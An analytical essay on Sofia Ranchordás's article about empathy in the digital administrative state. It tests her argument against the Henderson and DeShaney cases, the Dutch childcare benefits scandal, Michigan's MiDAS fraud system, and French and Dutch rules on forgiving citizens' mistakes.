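# Sofia Ranchordás's "Empathy in the Digital Administrative State" and its reception

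## The article and what it means by administrative empathy

Sofia Ranchordás's *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* (2022) is an article on administrative law, which governs how public authorities make decisions and how citizens can challenge them. It appeared in volume 71 of the *Duke Law Journal*, starting at page 1341. At the time, Ranchordás held chairs at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands and at LUISS Guido Carli in Italy; she later moved from Groningen to Tilburg. She argues that as governments move services online and leave decisions to software, they are losing the capacity to understand and forgive citizens' mistakes, and that the law should protect this capacity.

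Ranchordás borrows the term "administrative state" from American legal scholarship and applies it to any country whose legislature has transferred so much power to public authorities that they make most of the important decisions. Digitalization here means moving forms, notices and services onto websites, apps and digital identities. Automation means having software assess a case, or decide it in place of an official. A town that takes parking permit applications online but has a clerk read each one has digitalized the service without automating it.

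Automation can also help citizens. Ranchordás mentions Louisiana's health department, which used enrollment records from a food assistance program to sign people up for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, without a separate application. This removed the risk of mistakes on the application form.

In many cases, the software replaces a street-level bureaucrat, an official who deals with the public directly, such as a benefits caseworker. The law often leaves such officials some discretion, meaning room to choose between outcomes. For example, a caseworker may be allowed to accept a late form for a good reason, but that discretion is lost if a program rejects every form submitted after midnight.

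With those terms in place, the thesis comes down to five premises (the numbering is not hers):

1. People make mistakes, especially with government forms that combine difficult language and short deadlines.
2. Officials could sometimes forgive a first mistake or an oversight.
3. Digital and automated systems often apply the rules without regard to the circumstances behind a mistake.
4. Vulnerable citizens bear most of the cost, since they are the most likely to err and gained the most from officials' leniency.
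5. The law should therefore protect empathy as a value of administrative law.

The weakest part of this argument is its account of how forgiving officials used to be. Ranchordás writes of their "occasional" empathy but offers no measure of it, and some of her own examples suggest a lack of it. She cites the legal scholar William H. Simon, who complained in 1983, well before online government, that reforms to the American welfare system had left claimants less trusting and more bewildered. In her conclusion she grants that human officials can be inflexible and unwilling to listen. Her evidence can therefore show that some systems left no point at which an official could have been lenient, but not how much empathy automation has removed. For the former she relies mainly on two benefit scandals, one Dutch and one in Michigan. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Cary Coglianese had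 already raised the risk of a less empathic government.

The last premise also holds only if leniency toward honest mistakes was good administration and not just favoritism, which the other four premises do not establish. Ranchordás argues that empathy serves fair procedure and equal treatment, and so makes government more legitimate.

### Who counts as vulnerable

Ranchordás uses "vulnerable" broadly, to cover lasting conditions such as blindness as well as old age, low literacy, weak digital skills, extreme poverty and the death of a loved one. She argues that governments undercount vulnerable people because they tend to include only those with proven disabilities. She also distinguishes vulnerability that is inherent in a person from vulnerability that arises from a situation. A digital service can cause the second kind, for example when someone who managed well with a paper form starts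 making mistakes because the form now requires an unfamiliar login and a scanned document.

The idea that anyone can end up in this position comes from the American legal theorist Martha Albertson Fineman. In *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008), she treats vulnerability as a universal and constant part of the human condition, and in *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality* (2017) she adds that it takes different forms in different individuals. She criticizes what she calls the liberal legal subject, described in *What Vulnerability Theory Is and Is Not* as the autonomous, independent and fully functioning adult whom lawmakers have in mind. Ranchordás applies this to websites, arguing that governments design digital services for that same adult, who has a working connection and knows how to use it. She notes that many people do not fit this description, citing a Pew Research Center survey from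 early 2021 in which 7 percent of Americans did not use the internet.

Ranchordás borrows from Fineman but departs from her on whether to label particular groups as vulnerable. Fineman objects to such labels because they set those groups apart from everyone else, while Ranchordás keeps the category of "vulnerable citizens" and writes that digital exclusion falls mostly on women, minorities, older people and the less educated. An agency would have trouble working with either idea alone. If everybody is vulnerable, an official has no reason to grant one claimant more time than another, but a fixed list of groups would miss the well-educated widower who stops opening his mail. The situational part of Ranchordás's account is the part an agency could use, because it focuses on what a given person can manage at the time, with the form in front of them.

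### From an ability to a duty

"Empathy" entered English only in the twentieth century, as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Psychologists distinguish an emotional side from a cognitive one, and the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, a self-assessment that Ranchordás describes, covers both. An emotional item asks whether it upsets respondents to see someone treated disrespectfully, and a cognitive item asks whether they can tell when others are sad even if they don't say so. Sympathy, or feeling sorry for someone, belongs to the emotional side. Compassion in ordinary use adds a wish to relieve the suffering. Ranchordás does not strictly separate compassion from empathy, and in her discussion of judges, compassion mainly helps them imagine a case from several sides. She writes that people feel empathy as well as practice it, but she does not want more emotion in government,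 because she thinks emotional arguments tend to focus on one perspective. Her concept of empathy is therefore mostly cognitive.

In her abstract, Ranchordás describes empathy as an ability to relate to others and understand a situation from multiple perspectives. In the definitions section, she describes it as the ability to recognize, understand, and respond to what other people are facing and worried about. She presents administrative empathy as a new concept and defines it as the duty of public authorities to gather multiple perspectives on citizens' needs and to keep their interactions with citizens meaningful and inclusive.

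These versions differ slightly. Only the middle one includes a response, and understanding does not guarantee one. A skilled interrogator, for example, understands a suspect's position very well and uses it against him. Only the duty covers the quality of contact between citizen and government, which is not a mental ability.

Treating empathy as a duty rather than an ability means that it binds the authority and is owed to every claimant. Officials differ in their ability to empathize, and they may not use it. Ranchordás cites research in which officials' empathy varied with the attitude citizens brought to the encounter, and she notes a concern that officials may empathize only with people who share their background. If empathy were only an ability, a claimant's chances would depend on which official handled the file.

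Treating empathy as a duty rather than an ability also changes what would count as proof. Psychologists can measure an ability with a questionnaire, whereas a court reviewing the duty could check the file to see what the authority asked and whom it heard. An official could therefore satisfy the duty without feeling anything, and a kind official could still breach it by never speaking to the person concerned.

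Put this way, administrative empathy resembles the right to be heard. Any difference lies in who has to act. A right to be heard helps people who come forward, while Ranchordás wants authorities to look for what they may have missed, which matters most for people who never saw the notice. She would apply the duty both before a decision (ex ante), when an authority chooses whether to automate and how to design a service, and afterwards (ex post), when someone has made a mistake. It would bind courts and tribunals only under narrower conditions.

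Ranchordás says that none of this amounts to individualized justice, which means deciding each case on its particular facts even where a general rule would lead to a different result. In a later paper, Beck and Ranchordás call the balance between general laws and exceptions for special cases delicate. Her duty remains distinct from individualized justice as long as it concerns what an authority must find out, but the distinction becomes hard to maintain once the duty also governs what the authority must then decide.

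Ranchordás's concept of administrative empathy excludes machine "empathy". Some software infers a person's emotions, fatigue or attention from bodily signals, and she thinks that imitating human feeling in this way could lead to the manipulation of both citizens and officials. She is more open to systems that take account of personal circumstances. A benefits program that checked for a recent hospital stay before issuing a penalty would seem to qualify, since it wouldn't need to infer emotions. But she thinks only human decision-makers can choose to be empathic.

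### Two Supreme Court cases

Ranchordás discusses two American cases in some detail to show empathy, or its absence, in law. Neither involves computers, so they are a fair test of the concept by itself.

David Henderson served in the military during the Korean War. In 1992 the Department of Veterans Affairs rated him 100 percent disabled by paranoid schizophrenia, and in 2001 he claimed an additional benefit for care at home. The department's appeals board denied the claim on August 30, 2004. He had 120 days to appeal to a specialized court for veterans' claims, and his notice of appeal arrived 15 days late. As the court's Chief Judge Greene later recounted, Henderson said that his disability had prevented him from filing on time, and the court ordered him to supply medical or other evidence. It first dismissed the appeal because he had not shown that the illness caused the delay, then agreed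 to reconsider.

Meanwhile, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that a deadline for ordinary civil appeals was "jurisdictional", meaning that a court has no power to hear a late appeal, whatever the excuse. The veterans' court concluded that its own deadline was also jurisdictional and dismissed Henderson's appeal again.

In *Henderson v. Shinseki* (2011), all eight participating U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed. Justice Samuel Alito found no clear sign that Congress had wanted the 120-day limit to be jurisdictional. The wording did not mention jurisdiction, and Congress had put the limit in a subchapter headed "Procedure" rather than in the separate one for jurisdiction. He gave most weight to the surrounding benefits system, in which veterans can file a first claim at any time, the department must help them collect evidence, and they get the benefit of the doubt when the evidence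 is evenly balanced. An old rule that judges read benefit laws in favor of members of the armed services also supported his conclusion.

Ranchordás concludes from Henderson's case that judges should consider a missed deadline in light of the purpose of the field of law and the specific position of the parties. The opinion supports her point about the field of law. It gives much less support to her point about the parties, because Henderson's illness played no part in the reasoning, which would have been the same for a healthy veteran who had lost track of the date. The U.S. Supreme Court, which ruled after Henderson had died, also did not excuse the late filing. It sent the case back and took no view on equitable tolling, the doctrine that lets a court suspend a deadline for someone whom circumstances kept from meeting it.

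Judges had taken the claimant's perspective before the case reached the Supreme Court. A dissent in the Federal Circuit's *Henderson v. Shinseki*, which the Supreme Court reversed, quoted a 2004 ruling that rigid enforcement of the deadline would be "both ironic and inhumane", because the illness that stops a veteran from filing is often the one for which he seeks compensation. After the reversal, the veterans' court again held that the deadline could be tolled, as the Federal Circuit's *Sneed v. Shinseki* (2013) confirms. Congress had thus built empathy into the veterans' benefits system and judges had built it into tolling, and ordinary interpretation was enough to give effect to both.

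A later case makes it harder to credit empathy with the result in Henderson's case. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*, a veteran named Arellano wanted his disability benefits backdated to the day after his discharge in 1981. He had missed a one-year limit and said that mental health problems had kept him from understanding his rights. The U.S. Supreme Court (2023) refused, reasoning that Congress had already considered fairness when it set the limits on backdating and may prefer predictable rules even where they produce harsh results. Arellano's story invites at least as much understanding as Henderson's, but the cases came out differently because the statutes differed.

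The other case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989). A Wisconsin county had received reports since 1982 that a father was abusing his son, Joshua, and a caseworker visited the home and recorded the injuries she saw. In March 1984 the father beat the four-year-old so badly that he fell into a coma and suffered permanent brain damage. Joshua and his mother sued under the Due Process Clause, which forbids a state to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. They lost six to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist held that the clause restrains the state's own conduct and gives people no general right to protection from private violence. The state has a duty to protect someone when it restrains their liberty, for instance in a prison or a hospital, but Joshua had been living with his father.

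Following a 1990 note by Benjamin Zipursky, Ranchordás argues that compassion could have improved this judgment, especially how it characterized the facts. She adds that compassion would extend to the caseworkers and their department as well as to the victim. But Rehnquist did consider the caseworkers. He wrote that if they had taken the boy away too soon, they would probably have faced charges under the same clause for intruding on the family. He also acknowledged "natural sympathy" for Joshua but declined to follow it.

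Justice William Brennan's dissent is better evidence for Ranchordás. He called his disagreement "a point about perspective". The majority started from the absence of any general right to government help, so the county seemed merely to have stood by. Brennan started from the fact that Wisconsin had set up a system that sent every report of abuse to a single department. Neighbors, police officers and hospital staff could feel they had done their part once they had reported, so when the department did nothing, nobody else stepped in. This is perspective-taking in the cognitive sense, and it brings out an important fact, but it does not settle the case. Brennan also needed a generous reading of precedents about a prisoner and a psychiatric patient, and a judge could accept his whole description and still hold that only physical custody creates a duty. Justice Harry Blackmun went further. Since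 the precedents could be read broadly or narrowly, he decided on the basis of compassion and preferred the "sympathetic" reading. Ranchordás gives empathy less power than that, writing that it alerts decision-makers to a moral choice but provides no concrete answer.

*DeShaney* also exposes a weakness in Ranchordás's definition that she does not discuss. The caseworker made nearly twenty visits, had reports from the hospital and the police, and recorded her own suspicions in detail. If the duty is to gather perspectives and keep up contact, the department did rather well, unless "meaningful" is read very strictly. But it failed to respond, and Ranchordás includes response when she defines empathy as an ability but omits it when she turns that ability into a duty.

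## The Dutch and Michigan benefit scandals as evidence

Both scandals Ranchordás discusses involve social benefits, an area most Western governments have heavily automated to check eligibility and detect fraud. In each, a public authority harshly penalized people who had made small mistakes and who then struggled to appeal. Dutch officials and judges read their statute as requiring full repayment even from honest parents. Michigan law, by contrast, reserved heavy penalties for deliberate fraud, but the state's software could not distinguish fraud from mistakes.

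### The Dutch childcare benefits

Since 2005, Dutch parents have been able to claim an allowance toward childcare costs that depends on their income. The tax authorities, who administered it, came to suspect parents partly through a risk-classification model, software that helped them check applications. One of its indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. The authorities also pursued "facilitators", intermediaries they suspected of helping others commit fraud. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), a set of written answers to the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a committee of inquiry explained that officials in this campaign added names, addresses and sometimes nationality to fraud signals, and that such data moved freely around the tax service.

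The committee listed errors that had cost families their entire allowance, such as a wrong date of birth, a wrong hourly rate, a missing signature, or a payment the parents could not fully prove. Under Section 26, parents had to return the whole amount once the authorities established that they had wrongly paid out money. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not document one small payment might owe all €10,000, with interest and at short notice. Ranchordás quotes one mother, from a news report, who ended up €92,000 in debt and had bailiffs come to her door for her son's car.

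When parents appealed, judges overwhelmingly sided with the tax office, and the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, offered no relief. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), an earlier parliamentary committee concluded that the administrative courts had helped to perpetuate a ruthless application of the law, "over and above what was prescribed by law". Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on January 15, 2021. According to a later Dutch government account, the cabinet spoke of a "black page" in the government's history in its formal response to the committee that day.

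Ranchordás writes in her introduction that "sets of algorithms" mistakenly labeled 26,000 families as fraudsters between 2011 and 2021, but she later gives the number as more than 20,000. The newspaper passage she quotes to support the larger figure contains only the smaller one, which counts families whom the authorities pursued for fraud and ordered to repay. Neither figure measures how many families an algorithm had selected.

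People disagree about how much of the affair the algorithm explains. Krott's *Kritische theorie en de toeslagenaffaire* (2023) puts a discriminatory algorithm at the center. This is hard to accept as a full explanation, because the wrongful accusations began around 2012, whereas the 2020 committee found discriminatory use of the citizenship indicator between March 2016 and October 2018 "at least". The indicator may have been in use earlier, but officials were also handling nationality data themselves in the campaign against facilitators.

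The algorithm mainly affected who came under suspicion, while the statute and the courts determined how much parents had to repay for a mistake. Without the model, a parent whom an official had picked at random would still have lost the whole allowance over a missing signature. If the authorities had used the model but not demanded full repayment, they would still have singled out foreign nationals, which is a serious wrong in itself, but most of the bills would have been small. The errors on the committee's list also have little to do with websites, since people leave signatures off paper forms too.

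The 2024 inquiry supports this division. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), covers thirty years of fraud policy, and the committee investigated computing alongside political debate, legislation and management methods. The committee addressed its recommendations mainly to legislators, officials and judges. It did not investigate what officials intended when they used nationality data, so it could not say whether any of them discriminated on purpose.

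The committee's answers also include an example of the same rigidity arising without software. From January 2013, the Dutch Fraud Act set the standard fine for breaking benefit rules at 100 percent of the amount at stake. The UWV, an agency that pays social insurance benefits, had warned that a fine required proof of personal blame and that the rules contained no criteria for it. Nobody acted on the warning, and the UWV applied the law strictly. In November 2014 the Central Appeals Tribunal, another high court, ruled that every fine must fit the seriousness of the breach, the degree of blame and the person's circumstances. A different statute governed childcare benefits, but this case shows officials enforcing a harsh rule they had doubts about and judges softening it.

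In April 2024 the committee observed that the compensation process, which was outside its remit, was going badly and causing a great deal of discontent and distrust.

### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went live at the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency in October 2013. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan gave the most detailed account of how it worked in a December 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, drawing on contracts, case files and testimony. MiDAS checked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. When it found one, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with ten days to answer online or fourteen on paper. It then applied "logic trees", fixed sequences of rules that the agency had written and a contractor had coded. Under these rules, failing to reply counted as intentional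 fraud, as did certain answers, even from people who also stated that they had not meant to mislead anyone.

Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, had drawn benefits in the first half of 2013 and had opted for electronic notices. Her former employer objected that she had quit voluntarily. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check the account. By then she was no longer claiming benefits, and she later admitted that she had deleted agency emails and left letters in the account unread. A year later the agency, using MiDAS, found that she had committed fraud because she had not replied. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. This is the 400 percent penalty that Ranchordás mentions, and it was the maximum under Michigan's statute.

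Claimants had thirty days to appeal. The notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause, and many people learned of the finding only after the deadline. MiDAS then demanded payment with interest. If claimants did not pay, it triggered the seizure of their tax refunds, and the agency then garnished their wages. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, had moved, and several of the agency's letters came back as undeliverable. The state still took $5,983.71 from her wages and tax refunds. She conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake, which makes her the kind of citizen Ranchordás is concerned with.

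Ranchordás writes that existing legal frameworks allowed such treatment through strict application of the law. For Michigan this is mostly wrong. Applying the law strictly would have required proof of intent, which MiDAS was not programmed to establish. In September 2015 an administrator at the U.S. Department of Labor warned the agency's director that every fraud finding required a full investigation and that an automated system could not conduct one. That November the department formally found a breach of federal regulations. The agency had also heard objections from its own staff. In its later summary judgment ruling in the same case, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan cited testimony from Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, that he had advised against the fraud decision trees and that his advice "went unheeded".

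Other causes had little to do with software. When an employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures, a consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, recommended spreading the claimant's earnings evenly over the period. This could make people appear to have worked in weeks when they had not. For another plaintiff, Khadija Cole, the agency recorded wages of exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. According to Ranchordás, the agency had also shed more than 400 workers. The penalties also brought in money. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) put penalties and interest at about $155 million that year, up from a little over $3 million in 2011, and noted that legislators had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget.

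### What the Michigan courts decided

Ranchordás takes several of her details, including the dormant accounts and the unanswered help line, from a 2019 appeal ruling in Cahoo's case, in which the judges had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true. Later evidence was less one-sided. In the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the majority found that the four remaining plaintiffs had finished drawing benefits before the agency accused them, and that the agency had sent each of them notices, with a right to appeal, months or years before it took any money. The majority granted immunity to the last two officials in the case because no earlier decision had clearly forbidden such a procedure. It left open whether the notices were constitutional, and the claims against two contractors were still pending.

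Claimants did better in a separate state case, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), in which people whom MiDAS had flagged sued the agency itself. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that they could seek damages for a breach of due process where state law provides no other remedy, as Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) recounts. In October 2022 the state agreed to settle for $20 million. A judge gave the settlement final approval on January 29, 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

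The settlement covered only a small share of those affected. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports the agency's estimate that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, but only those who had lost money without a chance to be heard could join. Their lawyers put that group at a little over 3,000. Separately, the agency had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 residents by early 2019, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

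Ranchordás suggests that activists, lawyers and courts kept the Michigan scandal from having the lasting effects of the Dutch one. They did stop the practice fairly quickly. The agency switched off automated fraud decisions in August 2015, and state law now forbids fraud findings based only on mismatches a computer has identified. But the settlement payments came more than eight years after the switch-off.

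### What the error rates measure

Ranchordás gives three error rates for MiDAS, all from the state's own review of fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. The early results appear in Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) and the final ones in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

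| Share reversed | Findings reviewed | How the agency had made them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 22,427 | By computer (early results) | Michigan Building Trades |
| 85% | 40,195 | By computer (final results) | Michigan Talent Investment Agency |
| 44% | 22,589 | Computer flag, then referral to an investigator | Michigan Talent Investment Agency |

The 93 percent figure is an early, partial result, and 85 percent is the better figure for fully automated decisions. Ranchordás introduces the 93 percent with the claim that MiDAS was more likely than a human to mistake small errors for fraud, but the early review did not compare MiDAS with humans. Her figure of 34,000 false accusations is 85 percent of the 40,195 automated findings. Adding the reversals in the investigators' cases brings the total to about 44,000, or 70 percent of all the findings reviewed, so her figure is about 10,000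 too low. These totals count cases, however, and one person could have several. The final review also left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals.

All three rates measure how often the state withdrew a finding of fraud, not how often the claimant had been entitled to the money. The state said that in most of the reversals, residents had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Ranchordás writes that the errors unjustly left thousands of people without unemployment benefits, but more often the injustice was that the state treated an overpayment as a crime and multiplied the debt.

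### Human review and earlier leniency

Ranchordás reads the 44 percent as a sign that the human in the loop, the person who checks an automated system's proposals, often trusted the system. The court record suggests a simpler explanation. Staff could make fraud findings themselves, using the same logic trees as the software. In the file of a plaintiff named Michelle Davison, employees' names appear beside every entry but one. The agency had mailed her questionnaire to an address in Flint that she thought she had already left. She phoned in a new address in December, but nobody sent the questionnaire again, and the agency issued a fraud finding in January 2015. She had it overturned in 2017. Officials who have to treat silence as fraud will reach the same result as the software whether or not they trust it.

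Interim figures from the investigators' cases support this reading. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 findings reviewed so far. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, a practice the Department of Labor later disallowed. The other reversals make up about 13 percent of the cases reviewed. Most of the failures in this group therefore came from one bad rule, and a kinder investigator would have had to break it to avoid them. Some of the reversed findings may have been correct, since the agency also reversed wage-averaging cases when an employer would not supply weekly figures.

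In another 15 percent of the reversals, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new. These roughly one thousand reversals made up only about 7 percent of the cases reviewed, but they are the closest thing in either scandal to a measure of what contact with citizens can achieve.

The gap between 85 and 44 percent is a poor measure of what human review adds, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, and the ones it referred may have involved stronger evidence of fraud. Even so, 44 percent is a very bad result for a safeguard, and it supports Ranchordás's view that having a human in the loop is not enough.

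None of these rates covers the years before MiDAS, so they cannot show how lenient officials used to be. The best evidence of their earlier leniency is in the Michigan court record, and Ranchordás does not use it. While advising on fraud detection, CSG urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they saw it as "too punitive on the claimant". It also suggested removing questionnaire answers that led to findings of no fraud, such as calling the overpayment a mistake.

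This is one consultant's impression, without numbers, and some of that reluctance may have let real fraud through. But it does show that Michigan had some leniency before it automated these decisions. It also suggests that the loss was partly deliberate. CSG had wanted an examiner to review the software's recommendations, though an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. The agency instead let the software decide many cases alone. Ranchordás has no similar evidence for the Netherlands, where the repayment rule dates from the laws that created the allowance and officials may never have had much room to forgive.

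## Proposals for human contact, inclusive design and forgiving mistakes

Several of Ranchordás's proposals would take effect before anyone decides a case. She wants governments to ask whether they need to automate a service at all, and to weigh effects on people, such as discrimination, against the benefits. For poverty policy, she recommends minimal automation because poverty has many causes and can't be reduced to categories, but she doesn't say how much automation is minimal. One of her own examples, Louisiana's automatic Medicaid enrollment, serves people on low incomes, so she presumably objects more to using software to judge poor people than to using it to help them.

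She saw a first step toward such restraint in the European Commission's 2021 proposal to regulate artificial intelligence, which would have banned some systems outright, including facial recognition in publicly accessible areas. The proposal became the EU's AI Act in 2024, and its bans took effect in February 2025. The facial recognition ban is narrower than she suggests, because it covers only live identification for law enforcement and has exceptions. Software that assesses people for public benefits remains legal. The Act classes it as high-risk and requires safeguards such as human oversight, but it does not require automation to be kept to a minimum.

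### Contact with a person

In a subsection titled "The Right to Meaningful Contact with Government", Ranchordás argues that contact should mean more than an automated email, but only in "life-changing government transactions". Citizens would not have a right to deal with an official every time. Her main suggestion is to merge government hotlines and give callers better help. She also wants institutions to reach out to people and keep up relationships with them, citing Hilary Cottam's book *Radical Help*.

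Losing a disability benefit would surely count as life-changing and a parking fine would not, but many decisions fall in between. A fine of a few hundred euros can push one household into debt and barely affect another, and an agency may not know how a household will be affected until it contacts them.

Ranchordás also calls for "valid offline alternatives" but does not say what would make one valid. In advice on a bill, the Dutch Council of State (Raad van State) explained that since 2004 the General Administrative Law Act has allowed electronic communication only if the authority and the citizen both choose it, but that other statutes may depart from this general rule. A citizen's right to paper therefore depends on the statute governing each service. European human rights law may add little protection. Ranchordás reports that the European Court of Human Rights accepted the Dutch shift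 to online notices as proportionate because so many people have internet access.

On July 2, 2026, the Dutch lower house adopted a motion to investigate how, and how soon, the government could still create a right to personal contact, according to the Eerste Kamer's (Senate's) record of the votes, *Overzicht van stemmingen in de Tweede Kamer* (2026).

### Simpler services and the Estonian model

Ranchordás also wants plain language, pre-filled forms, help with digital services, and courses for adults with weak digital skills. She likes a French government website, Oups ("oops"), that lists common mistakes around events such as a move, a birth or a death in the family. It also offers checklists in simple language. She concedes that the site reaches only people who are already online and can find it.

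Ranchordás considers Estonia the only Western country so far with a truly transformational digital government. Public authorities there may not ask people for information already held in a database connected to X-Road, the country's main e-government system. She writes that citizens receive most benefits automatically, though she adds in a footnote that new parents are offered the benefits they are due and have to confirm the offer. They could still forget to confirm, but they don't risk making mistakes on an application form.

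She also repeats an estimate that digitalization saves each Estonian thirty minutes per transaction, or 5.4 working days a year. Saving that many eight-hour days would take about 86 transactions per person per year, so the annual figure looks high unless it includes many routine digital signatures.

Ranchordás doubts that a larger and more diverse country could easily copy Estonia, whose small size, solid internet infrastructure and constitution helped it. She thinks other countries can still learn from its broad institutional changes, its coordination between government and business, and its practice of rethinking reforms about every fifteen years.

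Estonia helps citizens largely by removing the need for contact with government, while Ranchordás's other proposals add contact. The two approaches are compatible if an agency uses its own data to pay routine claims and keeps its staff for cases where something has gone wrong. But this requires authorities to share personal data, and in the Dutch childcare affair, data shared freely within the tax service helped to put families under suspicion. Banning authorities from asking citizens for the same information twice also does not correct wrong entries in the database.

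The Netherlands is trying a more cautious version. On September 29, 2026, the lower house passed a bill on proactive services, Enneking reported in *Kamer stemt in met Wet proactieve dienstverlening* (2026). The bill would let municipalities use personal data, and exchange it with the tax authorities, to tell residents that they may be entitled to social assistance or other support. Residents would apparently still have to claim it.

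### The duty to forgive

Once someone has made a mistake, Ranchordás would give authorities a duty to forgive and assist people in exceptional circumstances, such as severe illness or extreme poverty. An authority would decide case by case, guided by proportionality, and ask whether the person could have acted differently. She lists four things the duty could involve:

- excusing a missed deadline
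- allowing more time to supply evidence
- holding extra hearings to understand the person's position
- making the authority prove what an automated system has detected, so that a vulnerable citizen does not have to disprove it

Only excusing a missed deadline is forgiveness in the ordinary sense. Extra time and hearings help the authority get the facts right, and a person whom software has wrongly flagged has done nothing that needs forgiving. The burden of proof can also decide the outcome, because the side that bears it loses if nobody can establish where a payment came from. In Michigan, where silence counted as fraud, requiring the authority to prove fraud would probably have been enough to prevent many of the findings.

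Ranchordás wants to limit exceptions so that automated systems remain efficient and the law remains certain. She says authorities will need further guidance on when and how to apply the duty. She draws precedents from France and the Netherlands.

### The French right to make a mistake

In 2018 the French parliament created a right to correct a mistake without punishment, popularly called the *droit à l'erreur*. Le Courrier des maires (2018) explained that the new law made general a set of scattered rules that already existed, notably in tax and social security. Article L. 123-1 of the French code on relations between the public and the administration protects someone who breaks a rule for the first time, or makes a slip when stating their situation, if they correct it on their own initiative or within the time the authority sets. The authority cannot then fine them or withhold a benefit as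 a penalty. The right does not cover bad faith or fraud, and it does not apply in some fields, such as public health and safety.

Both individuals and businesses can use the right, according to the tax site LégiFiscal. Local authorities needed a separate law, and the French Senate's law committee adopted a bill for one in January 2020, following a report by Bonnecarrère (2020). Ranchordás describes the right as allowing a "one-time mistake", but "first time" means the first time someone breaks a particular rule. Someone who has already used the right for an unreported change of address could presumably use it again for unreported income.

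The right to make mistakes does not excuse a late appeal. Article L. 123-1 protects people from sanctions, and losing a case by appealing too late is not a sanction. Whether the right covers late paperwork is less clear. The national pension fund CNAV (2019) wrote in a circular that it does not expressly cover a declaration someone never made, because an omission leaves nothing to correct. On late declarations, CNAV reasoned that being late implies the person knew of the deadline. Tax paid late still bears interest in principle, according to the Assemblée nationale's *La mise en œuvre du droit à l'erreur*.

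Unlike Ranchordás's duty, the French right gives people a second chance whatever their personal circumstances. This makes it simpler to apply, and nobody has to prove hardship to benefit from it. Under CNAV's circular, a pension fund must also presume good faith and prove any bad faith or fraud, which is close to the shift in the burden of proof that Ranchordás proposes.

Ranchordás wrote that little was known outside France about how the French right to make mistakes worked, and that it might promise too much. A French government factsheet, modernisation.gouv.fr's *Développer la confiance et le droit à l'erreur*, counts more than 455,588 uses in tax and social security since 2019, about 58 percent of them at the family benefit funds. The factsheet is undated, but it reports 3.5 million visits to the Oups site at about 121,000 a month, which is 29 months of visits, so the count probably ends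 in 2021 or early 2022. People clearly do get to use the right, but the figures leave out refusals and don't show how many of these people would have faced a penalty under the older rules. The National Assembly's report on the tax authority called for better monitoring.

### Late appeals in Dutch law

Ranchordás's Dutch precedent is a Council of State ruling of January 22, 2020. The text of the ruling, reprinted with a commentary by Drahmann (2020), shows that it concerned neighbors who objected late to someone else's building permit. Ranchordás's footnote wrongly says that it excused people for failing to use a permit within a year. Amsterdam had allowed five homes on the three floors above the neighbors' apartment. They had six weeks to object and were 18 days late. They had signed up for email alerts and ticked every option for permits near their address, but the city had filed this one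 under general information, a category for things like opening hours and household waste. The court decided they were not to blame for missing it.

The ruling therefore excused careful people whom the city had misled. Illness, poverty and weak digital skills played no part in it. Drahmann welcomed the ruling as a step in the right direction but was unsure that it marked a change of course. In 2017 the same court had held a technical failure of the alert service against a citizen, and in 2020 it repeated that people are responsible for finding out about permits themselves.

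A decision of September 9, 2021 fits Ranchordás's argument much better. Drahmann (2021) comments on the case in *Verschoonbare termijnoverschrijding en de berichtenbox*. A couple had applied for a supplement to their old-age pension. The Social Insurance Bank refused to process the application and put the refusal in the husband's online message box without sending an email alert, although it had sent him everything by post for the previous two years. He objected nearly seven weeks late.

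The Central Appeals Tribunal excused him, reasoning that citizens can't be expected to check a digital mailbox every week. When someone registers for digital mail without asking for alerts, the authority must confirm that this is what they want, for instance by sending a letter. If it hasn't done so, it generally cannot hold a late objection against the person, as long as they object within six weeks of learning of the decision. The authority can still try to show that the person knowingly gave up alerts, or opened the mailbox and left the message unread.

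A ruling of January 30, 2024 by the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal gave more weight to personal hardship. VBK's *Verschoonbare termijnoverschrijding* (2024), a law firm's summary, calls it a new course for the highest administrative courts. Authorities and judges must now take more account of circumstances such as serious illness, mental incapacity, an accident or the death of a relative. They should be slower to reply that the person could have found someone to act for them. They may not demand needlessly strict proof and must tell people what is still missing. They also have some room to excuse slight fault, especially when no third party is relying on the decision.

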